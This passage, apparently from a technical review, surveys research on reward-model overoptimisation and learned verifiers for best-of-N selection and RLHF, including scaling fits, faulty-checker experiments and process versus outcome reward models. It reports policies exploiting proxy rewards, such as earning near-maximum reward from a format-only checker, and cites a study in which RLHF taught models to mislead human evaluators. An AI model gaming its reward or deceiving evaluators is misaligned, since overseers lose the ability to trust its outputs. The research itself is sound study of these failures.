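For best-of-N, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gain erodes. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 at N = 10, peaks at 1.00 near N = 150, and falls to 0.81 at N = 10,000 and 0.66 at N = 60,000. The decline is slow because the KL grows only with the logarithm of N, so a developer who overshot the best N tenfold would lose little on this curve.

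The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right at the very start of training. The researchers found no formula that predicted the proxy scores well.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

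With larger proxies, gold scores peaked higher and then fell more slowly. When the policy and the data were held fixed, α and β for best-of-N changed roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, so results from small proxies could predict the peak for larger ones. In reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted every proxy size, and only β changed.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the proxies, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

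Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand selection equally well, whether they reached that error through size or data. If this held generally, held-out accuracy would be enough to choose a proxy, but a newer experiment gives reason to doubt it. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to judge which of two stories was better, then used these judges to train story-writing policies. One judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of a fixed set of test pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, yet the 250-step version trained the policy that the gold model rated higher.

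Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from selection, but both peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Raychev and colleagues compared four sizes and found that larger policies declined sooner when the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around training step 130 and the one with 4 billion around step 320, while the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run of about 460 steps. The two results are hard to compare directly because Gao and colleagues located the peaks by KL and Raychev and colleagues by training step.

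### Best-of-N compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N before the true reward peaked, and far more before it declined. Best-of-N only chooses among responses sampled from the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that movement affects neither the true reward nor the reward model's score. KL therefore isn't comparable between the two methods, and a developer can't use a safe limit found for one as the limit for the other.

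Reinforcement learning and best-of-N look more alike when plotted against the proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning gained less gold score than best-of-N for the same proxy score, but its gold score peaked higher.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point. In these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early. It left the policy at a smaller KL, but the gold score at any given KL was no better than without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

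### Why random error alone does not cause the decline

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes several ways this happens. One of them, regressional Goodhart, occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are imperfectly correlated. If a basketball team drafts players by height alone, it will get good players on average, but they will stand out less in skill than in height.

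Write the proxy score as X + Z, where X is the true reward and Z is an independent error, and suppose that both are normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true reward of a response with proxy score c is then

E[X | X + Z = c] = c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the true reward has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5, a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected true reward of 2, and a response with a proxy score of 6 has an expected true reward of 4. The gap between the two doubles, but the expected true reward still rises. With errors of this kind, harder selection has diminishing returns but never lowers the expected true reward.

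Something else must therefore cause the decline. One possibility is that the error has a different distribution. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if very large errors are common enough, extreme scores eventually carry no information about a bounded true reward. Gao and colleagues instead attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained on short answers may learn that longer is better and keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. On this reading, part of the gap between proxy and gold scores near the start is regressional, and β measures how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar responses.

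If unfamiliar responses are the problem, new labels on those responses should help. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the gold score if α and β stayed constant. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 410 million. In each round, the gold model labelled fresh responses from the latest policy. Overoptimisation generally shrank from round to round, and it shrank most when each new proxy was trained on comparisons from all rounds so far. It never disappeared, and for most variants the gains diminished after the third round.

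### How much selection a dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They assume that the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons is available, the policy may move by a KL of at most K, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. Under these assumptions, no method can gain more than

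σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Both limits follow from the earlier approximation that the highest of m normal draws is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, so even a method that always found the best of them could gain at most about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations. Similarly, a policy with a KL of K can do at most about as well as the best of e^K draws.

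Ignoring p, the gain therefore scales as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. More comparisons don't help when the KL budget K is small, and more selection doesn't help, and may do harm, when the dataset is small. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in step with log(pM). Since the KL of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, N may grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, pM.

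The recommendation doesn't give a value for N. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, and the paper's guaranteed gain depends on log(p√(2M)), which is smaller than the logarithm in the upper limit. If every comparison is relevant and M is 300,000, the two limits on the gain differ by a factor of only about 1.4, but the lower limit corresponds to choosing the best of about 800 responses and the upper limit to choosing the best of about 600,000.

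To test the formula, the researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-N with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Linear fits in log M, √M and M explained 99.0%, 80.3% and 57.1%, respectively.

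The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is thus good. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but √(log M) by only 1.4. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because log M fit the results for the smallest proxy about equally well. With the two larger proxies and error-free labels, the square-root form fit significantly better. The same trend appeared when the researchers added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels.

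These fits concern the height of the peak, which the researchers located using the gold scores. They don't test whether a developer who set K by the formula would get close to that peak. The researchers also approximated the outcome of reinforcement learning by reweighting stored responses instead of training policies.

### The same faulty checker in selection and training

In the gold-model experiments, a proxy's errors come from its limited size and data, and the experimenters don't control how many it makes. Hou controlled the error rate by flipping an answer checker's verdicts in the best-of-32 experiment on GSM8K described earlier. Hou also used the same faulty checkers as the reward for training the model. Another variant ignored the answer and accepted any response that contained the required answer tags.

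Selection and training start from different baselines, so the table also gives the share of the attainable gain achieved with each faulty checker. For selection, the attainable gain is the rise from 0.209 for a random sample to 0.772 for the exact checker, a score equal to the coverage of the 32 samples. For training, it is the rise from 0.183 for the untrained model to 0.444 for the model trained with the exact checker.

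| Checker | Best-of-32 | Share of gain kept | Accuracy after training | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.772 | 100% | 0.444 | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 0.531 | 57% | 0.421 and 0.459 | 91% and 106% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 0.287 | 14% | No test result | 61% and 83% on validation questions |
| Format only | 0.213 | 1% | 0.260 and 0.225 | 30% and 16% |

Where the table gives two training figures, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

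Flipping a tenth of the verdicts removed almost half of the gain from selection but did not measurably harm training. Selection returns a single candidate, and on a hard question most of the accepted candidates may be wrong. Training combines thousands of verdicts, so the errors partly cancel. With 10% flipped, a correct solution receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so the updates still favour correct solutions.

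Hou overstates the case in arguing further that the training algorithm exactly cancels the effect of flips on the average reward by subtracting each group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Flips also widen the spread of rewards within a group. For a question with a solve rate of 0.2, this makes the average advantage of a correct solution over a wrong one about 27% smaller than with an exact checker, even in a large group. The optimiser can partly compensate by adjusting its step size to the typical size of the updates. Flips also create false differences in groups where every solution is wrong. The weaker results with 30% flipped are consistent with harm that averaging doesn't remove.

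The format-only check differed in that it accepted every well-formed wrong answer, a mistake that averaging over more samples could not correct. The models trained with it followed the format in 97% of responses and earned nearly the maximum reward, but their accuracy stayed much closer to the untrained model's than to that of the model trained with the exact checker.

Only one training run used the exact checker, so the shares for training are imprecise. The flips were also unusually harmless, because a hash of the response and the reference answer determined each one, leaving no style or shortcut for the policy to learn. Studying errors that a policy can exploit requires different experiments.

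### What a simulated truth leaves out

A gold model is also a reward model and makes errors. On the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 samples answered a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, compared with 0.48 for a sponge. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is the gap between labels and what people actually want, and that reward models may share errors. If a proxy and a gold model both overrate long answers, choosing longer answers will look like real improvement.

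The story-writing experiment shows how much results can depend on the choice of gold model. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit, and it was right 79% of the time. Judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with the gold model more often on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight settings, policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached higher peak gold ratings. The gold model also answered at once and came from the same model family as the judges, so it may have shared their biases. A different judge preferred the stories from these policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy opened with the same line.

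Human judgement, unlike a gold model's score, is also inconsistent. The labellers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed with one another on only 66.9% of comparisons. A policy can also learn to mislead human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which covers question answering and programming, training on an imperfect reward increased how often evaluators approved wrong answers much more than training on an oracle reward did. An experiment without human evaluators cannot detect this. But according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), nearly all earlier studies of overoptimisation used synthetic settings, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run.

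For maths and code, a program can check the selected answers, so researchers can study the natural errors of reward models without a gold model. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five benchmarks, with up to 32 samples per prompt. Responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark, all on the same code benchmark. One of the six reward models did best with two samples and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. Three others made selection worse from the second sample on and lost 7.6 to 17.1 points. In a separate test on two sets of maths problems, four reward models that saw both the question and the answer showed no statistically clear decline with up to 256 samples.

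Declines therefore seem rarer with these reward models than the gold-model curves suggest, but these experiments also used far fewer samples. By the usual formula, 32 samples correspond to a KL divergence of 2.5 and 256 samples to 4.5, while Gao and colleagues went up to 10.

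## Learned verifiers tested on stored solutions to maths problems

In a stored-pool experiment, researchers generate many solutions to each problem, grade them all with an answer checker, and store the results so that they can test any selection method on the same solutions. To measure a method's performance with N samples, they draw random subsets of N solutions from the pool, apply the method to each subset, and average its success rate. They also calculate coverage from the same pool for comparison.

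Every verifier gets the same candidates, so none can score higher just by drawing better ones. Other researchers can also reuse a published pool. Iyengar, for example, tested real judges only on candidates and verdicts that other groups had released. But a pool represents only the generator that produced it. The subsets also overlap more as N approaches the size of the pool. When N equals the pool size, there is only one subset, so the last point on each curve is based on a single choice per problem.

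### A verifier for grade-school problems

Cobbe and colleagues trained their 2021 verifier on GSM8K in three steps, mainly using GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters:

1. Fine-tune a generator on about 7,500 training problems, going through them twice.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by its final answer.
3. Train a second model on these labelled solutions, going through them once, to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

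Training of the generator stopped early because further training made its solutions too similar. Its accuracy with one attempt kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell. At test time the generator wrote 100 solutions to each new problem, and the system submitted the one with the highest verifier score.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a single answer from the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues equate this with a 30-fold increase in model size, but the comparison excludes the computation needed to answer each problem. If all solutions are equally long, writing and scoring 100 of them with the small models takes about seven times as much computation as writing one with the large model.

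With little training data, the verifier did not help. Cobbe and colleagues think it learned the correct answers to the training problems before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. Larger verifiers needed fewer training problems to be useful.

The 6-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy rose with the number of solutions sampled per problem up to about 400, then declined. The researchers attribute the decline to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Theory predicts this pattern when a few wrong answers get the highest scores.

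Letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote on the answer worked better than submitting the top one. The best number of voters was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. The verifier can rank one wrong solution first, but it is less likely to rank several others with the same wrong answer near the top.

A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the verifier may have relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking each solution thoroughly.

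### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown and colleagues extended the test to much larger pools in 2024. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, generated 10,000 solutions to each of 128 problems from MATH. They then compared majority voting, best-of-N selection with a reward model, and voting weighted by the reward model's scores.

As the number of samples grew from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, or from about 106 problems to 126. Over the same range, the selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%, a gain of about one problem. All three selection methods levelled off at around 100 samples.

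Voting gains almost nothing at this stage because the newly covered problems are ones the generator rarely solves. If it solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, 100 samples include a correct solution only 39% of the time, while 10,000 almost certainly do. But among those 10,000, the correct answer gets only about 50 votes, while a wrong answer that appears in 1% of samples gets about 100. Further sampling doesn't change that ratio. Voting can find a rare correct answer only if the wrong answers are so scattered that each is even rarer.

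A reward model doesn't need the correct answer to be common, but when only 50 of 10,000 solutions are correct, best-of-N requires at least one of them to outscore all 9,950 wrong ones. This is much harder than comparing pairs of responses, which is what the reward model in this test did when it ranked highly on the reasoning part of a benchmark.

Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions that had reached the listed answer, to check whether the rare correct ones were lucky guesses. Over 90% used valid reasoning. On problems that the generator solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were valid, one was not, and the other three were for a problem whose listed answer was wrong. So there was valid reasoning for a better verifier to detect, at least on these easier problems.

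### Newer verifiers on a shared pool

In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave many newer verifiers the same pool of solutions to MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Their own verifier is a 4-billion-parameter model judge that can run Python code. Its forward pass tests whether each step of a solution follows from the one before, and its backward pass starts from the final answer and tests whether that answer meets the conditions of the problem. The table gives the percentage of problems answered correctly.

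| Verifier | Best-of-32 | Best-of-64 | Best-of-128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1, scores each step | 38.8 | 36.0 | 33.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scores the whole solution | 54.6 | 56.4 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scores each step | 65.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, used as a judge without further training | 70.0 | 72.6 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to check in both directions with code | 73.8 | 76.2 | 79.0 |

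The best verifier was still improving at 128 samples, so learned verifiers do not always plateau as early as they did in Brown and colleagues' experiment. The worst verifier lost five points over the same range, and on GSM8K it fell from 70.0% to 62.5%.

Zhang and colleagues emphasise a lead of 25.2 points over an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scores whole solutions. The lead over the 70-billion-parameter one in the table is 23.6 points. Most of the lead was there before their training, since the same 4-billion-parameter model used as an ordinary judge scored 72.4%, 6.6 points below the trained verifier. The trained verifier used 8,349 tokens (words or word fragments) on average to check one solution, against 2,560 for the ordinary judge, and took 2.7 times as long. The comparison does not include a majority vote, so it does not establish how much any of these verifiers adds to a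 method that needs only the samples.

### Combining weak verifiers

A developer can combine several weak verifiers instead of training a stronger one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, using 33 reward models and judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. A plain average gives the worst verifier as much influence as the best. Weights learned from a full set of correctness labels beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but a developer facing new problems has few labels. When the researchers learned the weights from 1% of the labels, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average.

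Their method, Weaver, estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. It first turns every score into a yes or no and discards the least useful verifiers. It then assumes that the remaining verifiers make independent mistakes once we know whether a solution is correct. Let q be the share of solutions that are correct, and let J be a verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. For any two verifiers i and j, the assumption implies

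P(both accept) − P(i accepts) × P(j accepts) = q(1 − q) × J_i × J_j

The left side can be calculated without labels, and a few labelled problems are enough to estimate q. Three verifiers give three equations with three unknowns. If q is 0.5 and the left sides are 0.12 for verifiers 1 and 2, 0.04 for 1 and 3, and 0.03 for 2 and 3, then J is 0.8 for verifier 1, 0.6 for verifier 2 and 0.2 for verifier 3, provided that all three do better than chance. Weaver fits such equations for all its verifiers at once. It then combines their verdicts, giving more weight to the reliable verifiers, to estimate the probability that each solution is correct.

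With solutions from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Weaver averaged 87.7% across several reasoning and maths tasks, close to the 86.7% of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. Weaver beat majority voting by an average of 13.5 points. Running dozens of large verifiers on every candidate is slow, so the researchers trained a single 400-million-parameter model to reproduce the combined score. This smaller model kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97%.

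The independence assumption is the weak point. Two verifiers that accept the same wrong answers agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. This raises the left side of the equation, so the method overestimates the accuracy of both.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Iyengar measured how often model judges accept the same wrong answers, using data released by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that include eight judges' verdicts on 100 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge accepted a wrong answer 50.7% of the time. If the judges had made independent mistakes at that average rate, six or more would have accepted at most about 15% of the wrong answers.

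Asking more judges did little to improve results on these problems. Iyengar compared one call to a random judge with the majority vote of nine such calls. Voting raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The final success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, depending on the number of candidates.

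The same procedure worked on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of correct ones by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

### Which verifier to pair with which generator

If models with similar training make similar mistakes, a model should be poor at checking its own solutions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks. They define verifier gain as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the share of all solutions that are correct.

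Verifier gain estimates the benefit of resampling until the verifier accepts a solution. In tests on 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem, it predicted the actual improvement better as the number of attempts grew. It ranks pairs more reliably than it predicts the size of the benefit, because pooling easy and hard problems overstates the precision ceiling.

Gains from verification were largest when the generator and verifier came from different model families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model judged its own solutions. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions generated by themselves or by other models in their family. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar the two models' solutions were in wording and content. Among pairs from different families, greater similarity was associated with more false positives and smaller gains.

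Part of this pattern may arise simply because strong generators leave less room for improvement. A verifier can add at most 10 percentage points to a generator that is right 90% of the time, but up to 60 to one that is right 40% of the time. When a strong model judges its own solutions, the generator is always strong, whereas the averages for different families include weaker generators. The researchers also suggest that the newest models they tested already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a second check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1–2% from Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

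Resetting the cut-off for each generator can fix part of the mismatch for reward models. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 70-billion-parameter one. With the same cut-off for both, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of 19 reward models. When each generator's cut-off was set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9. The difference was mostly that all the larger model's answers scored higher, which matters for an accept-or-reject system but not for best-of-N.

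### What verification costs

Comparisons at an equal number of samples favour model judges, because a judge may write more text about a solution than the solution contains. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, therefore compared judges with majority voting at an equal amount of computation. If one model writes S solutions and V verdicts on each, and a verdict is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

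C = S × (1 + λV)

The main judge was a fine-tuned version of the generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each verdict took twice as much computation as a solution (λ = 2). On MATH, the judge with 32 verdicts per solution matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. But checking eight solutions that way took as much computation as generating 520 unchecked ones. When both methods used the same small amount of computation, majority voting did better, and the judge needed eight times as much to match it. To beat the best result from voting by 3.8%, the judge needed 128 times as much.

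The judge eventually overtook voting because voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. The judge also helped most on the hardest problems, where its success rate was up to 30% higher than voting's in relative terms. The objection therefore applies to developers with ordinary budgets and problems of ordinary difficulty.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* that verification need not take much computation. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that reads a solution once and returns a score without generating any text. Scoring 32 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter generator added 2% to the computation. On one GPU, generating the solutions took 24 minutes and scoring them took 1.7 seconds. Having a trained 32-billion-parameter judge give one verdict per solution took over 50% more computation than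 generating the solutions.

Scores that take little compute were not much use on their own. The table shows accuracy with 32 samples on two years of AIME (an American competition exam), LiveBench Math (a broader set of maths problems) and GPQA.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
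| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Score-weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Best-of-32 lost to the plain vote on all three maths sets, but both methods that combine scores with votes beat it everywhere. Pessimistic verification takes the average score of the solutions that share an answer and subtracts a penalty for having few of them:

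average score − α × ln N / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of solutions with that answer, and Montgomery and colleagues set α to 0.5. For the eight scored solutions in the opening example, the single solution with answer 35 drops from 0.90 to 0.38, while the pair with answer 53 drops from 0.75 to 0.40. The method therefore rejects the overrated 35 but selects 53, which is also wrong. A combined method still needs the correct answer to have a reasonable number of votes or good scores.

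The improvements over voting are small. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so the 2.5-point lead on AIME 2025 amounts to less than one problem. The paper's error margins of about half a point reflect variation across repeated draws from the pool, not the choice of problems. The combined methods' lead on all four sets, with almost no extra computation, is better evidence.

Montgomery and colleagues also report that the faster system led the large judge by up to 15.3 points under the same time limit. That lead came at a limit of 13.8 minutes, which by their timings is roughly enough for the judge-based system to write and check one or two solutions, while the faster system can choose among 16. At 15.7 minutes, enough for the judge-based system to handle four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points. Above about 22.5 minutes, the judge-based system did better. Both papers thus find that a written verdict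 is worthwhile only once extra samples have stopped helping.

### What selection accuracy depends on

Researchers can use stored pools to measure the effects of five factors: the solve rate, the verifier's strength, blind spots that models share, the form of the answer, and the budget.

Whether a verifier improves on a vote among the samples depends on how often the generator solves the problem. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* describes a verifier that scores a solution by how probable its reasoning is, given the answer it reached. The test used 32 samples per GSM8K problem and counted only problems with both correct and wrong samples. On the 141 problems where correct samples were the minority, the verifier was right 38.3% of the time and the vote 19.3%. On the 331 where they were the majority, the verifier was right 92.7% of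 the time and the vote 99.7%. Compared with the vote, the verifier got about 27 more problems right in the first group and about 23 fewer in the second, and its overall lead of 76.5% to 75.4% was within the noise. Such a verifier is most useful on problems that the generator usually gets wrong, but a developer doesn't know in advance which those are.

A verifier can work well on one kind of problem but poorly on another. Iyengar found that submitting the solution with the highest Weaver score gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% when model judges chose the solution. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single call to a judge.

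Different generators, like different judges, tend to fail on the same problems. Across 128 MATH problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B. Each model solved the same 38 problems less than 5% of the time. Splitting the samples between the two models raised success by 1.6 points, compared with about 5 points if they had failed independently.

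The form of the answer affects how much a verifier can learn from it. In Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, the inverse reasoning verifier chose correctly 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the vote. The paper suggests that a full expression reveals much more of the solution's structure than the single number that answers a GSM8K problem. Lu and colleagues similarly found large verifier gains on Sudoku and smaller ones on factual recall, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. But a short program can check a Countdown expression or a Sudoku grid exactly, so these puzzles don't need a learned verifier. A developer who can choose the answer format will gain more from one that a program can check than from a better reward model.

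The best way to divide a budget between solutions and verdicts also depends on the task. Iyengar counted a judge's verdict as using the same amount of budget as a solution, and averaged results over budgets from 16 to 1,024 units per problem. On MATH-500, one verdict per solution came within 0.10 points of the best possible division, while nine fell 1.69 points short. On GPQA, one verdict fell 2.58 points short and nine fell 3.84 points short, because the best number was between one and nine and changed with the budget. Choosing the number from a pilot on other, labelled problems came within 0.06 points of the best division on MATH-500 and 0.02 on GPQA.

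## Training verifiers on final answers or on reasoning steps

The stored-pool experiments graded solutions by their final answers, so they would count sample H from the opening example as correct. Written out in steps, H runs:

1. There are 34 multiples of 3 from 1 to 100.
2. There are 19 multiples of 5.
3. Six numbers are multiples of both. Each of them appears in both counts, so subtract 12.
4. The answer is 34 + 19 − 12 = 41.

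The true counts are 33 and 20. Step 1 is one too high and step 2 is one too low, so the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. An outcome reward model is trained on the final-answer label, so the whole solution is labeled good, including both miscounts.

One such label does little harm, because an outcome reward model learns roughly how often solutions like the one it is scoring reach the right answer. If 100 training solutions contain a miscount like the one in step 1 and only 3 of them end correctly, the model should learn to give the miscount a score near 0.03. If 60 of them end correctly, the score should be near 0.6, which penalizes the miscount much less. The damage therefore depends on how often flawed reasoning still leads to the right answer.

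### Two error rates on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues measured the two kinds of error separately on GSM8K in 2022. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error is the share of right-answer solutions in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. The 70-billion-parameter generator wrote 96 solutions per problem. It had learned to imitate either human-written solutions or its own solutions that reached the right answer.

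| Generator imitated | Solution chosen by | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Its own right-answer solutions | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Its own right-answer solutions | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

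The two generators have almost the same final-answer accuracy. But with a majority vote, the one trained on its own right-answer solutions made reasoning errors nearly twice as often as the other. One of its solutions correctly gives 12 as the number of face masks a man uses every two days, but includes the statement "there are 2 days in a day".

The outcome reward model cut reasoning error from 11.4% to 4.4%, although it was trained without step labels. Its scores for individual steps agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels, which were based only on the final answer, 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, because wrong steps in grade-school maths rarely lead to the right answer.

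The comparison between the two reward models is weak. Annotators checked only 200 solutions with correct final answers per system and often disagreed. The process reward model's reasoning error is 0.5% if a mistake counts only when both annotators saw it, and 6.5% if it counts when either did. The corresponding range for the outcome reward model is 0.6% to 8.3%. The process reward model also started as a copy of the outcome reward model and then trained on just 1,560 annotated solutions.

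### Step labels on a larger scale

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with a version of GPT-4, problems from the harder MATH dataset and far more labels. Their labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. For most of the project they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

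The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current process reward model, because such a solution must contain a mistake that the model had missed. They retrained the model several times as labels came in. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, which made them poor training data for an outcome reward model. The researchers instead trained that model on 100 random solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large.

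On 500 test problems with 1,860 solutions each, choosing the solution that the process reward model scored highest gave the correct answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome reward model did slightly better than a majority vote, and the process reward model's lead over both grew with the number of solutions per problem. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model's accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions increased, while the process reward model's did not.

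The researchers also tried all three methods on recent exam questions, with 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

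The outcome reward model scored lower than the vote on all three AP exams, which are for advanced high-school students. It led overall only because of the AMC, a maths competition on which the vote did badly.

These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with small models, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

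- **Step labels:** the large model's verdict on each step up to the first mistake.
- **Whole-solution labels:** "correct" only if the large model accepted every step.
- **Final-answer labels:** "correct" if the answer matched.

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, and final-answer labels gave the worst results when selecting from 500 samples. Whole-solution labels mark solutions like H as wrong but don't show where the mistake is. Their advantage over final-answer labels therefore measures the harm from marking flawed solutions as correct when their answers are right. The advantage of step labels over whole-solution labels measures the value of locating the mistake.

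Some of the large model's labels were wrong. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the bags end up with their original contents. The large model accepted a solution that overlooked Bob's choice between two balls of the same colour and so gave 1/6 instead of 1/3.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier GSM8K results to scale. In their experiments, a verifier trained on a small set of step labels performed about as well as one trained on a large set of final-answer labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. Reaching the same performance took about 2.6 times as many step labels when the solutions to label were chosen at random as when they were convincing wrong ones.

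### Step labels from rollouts

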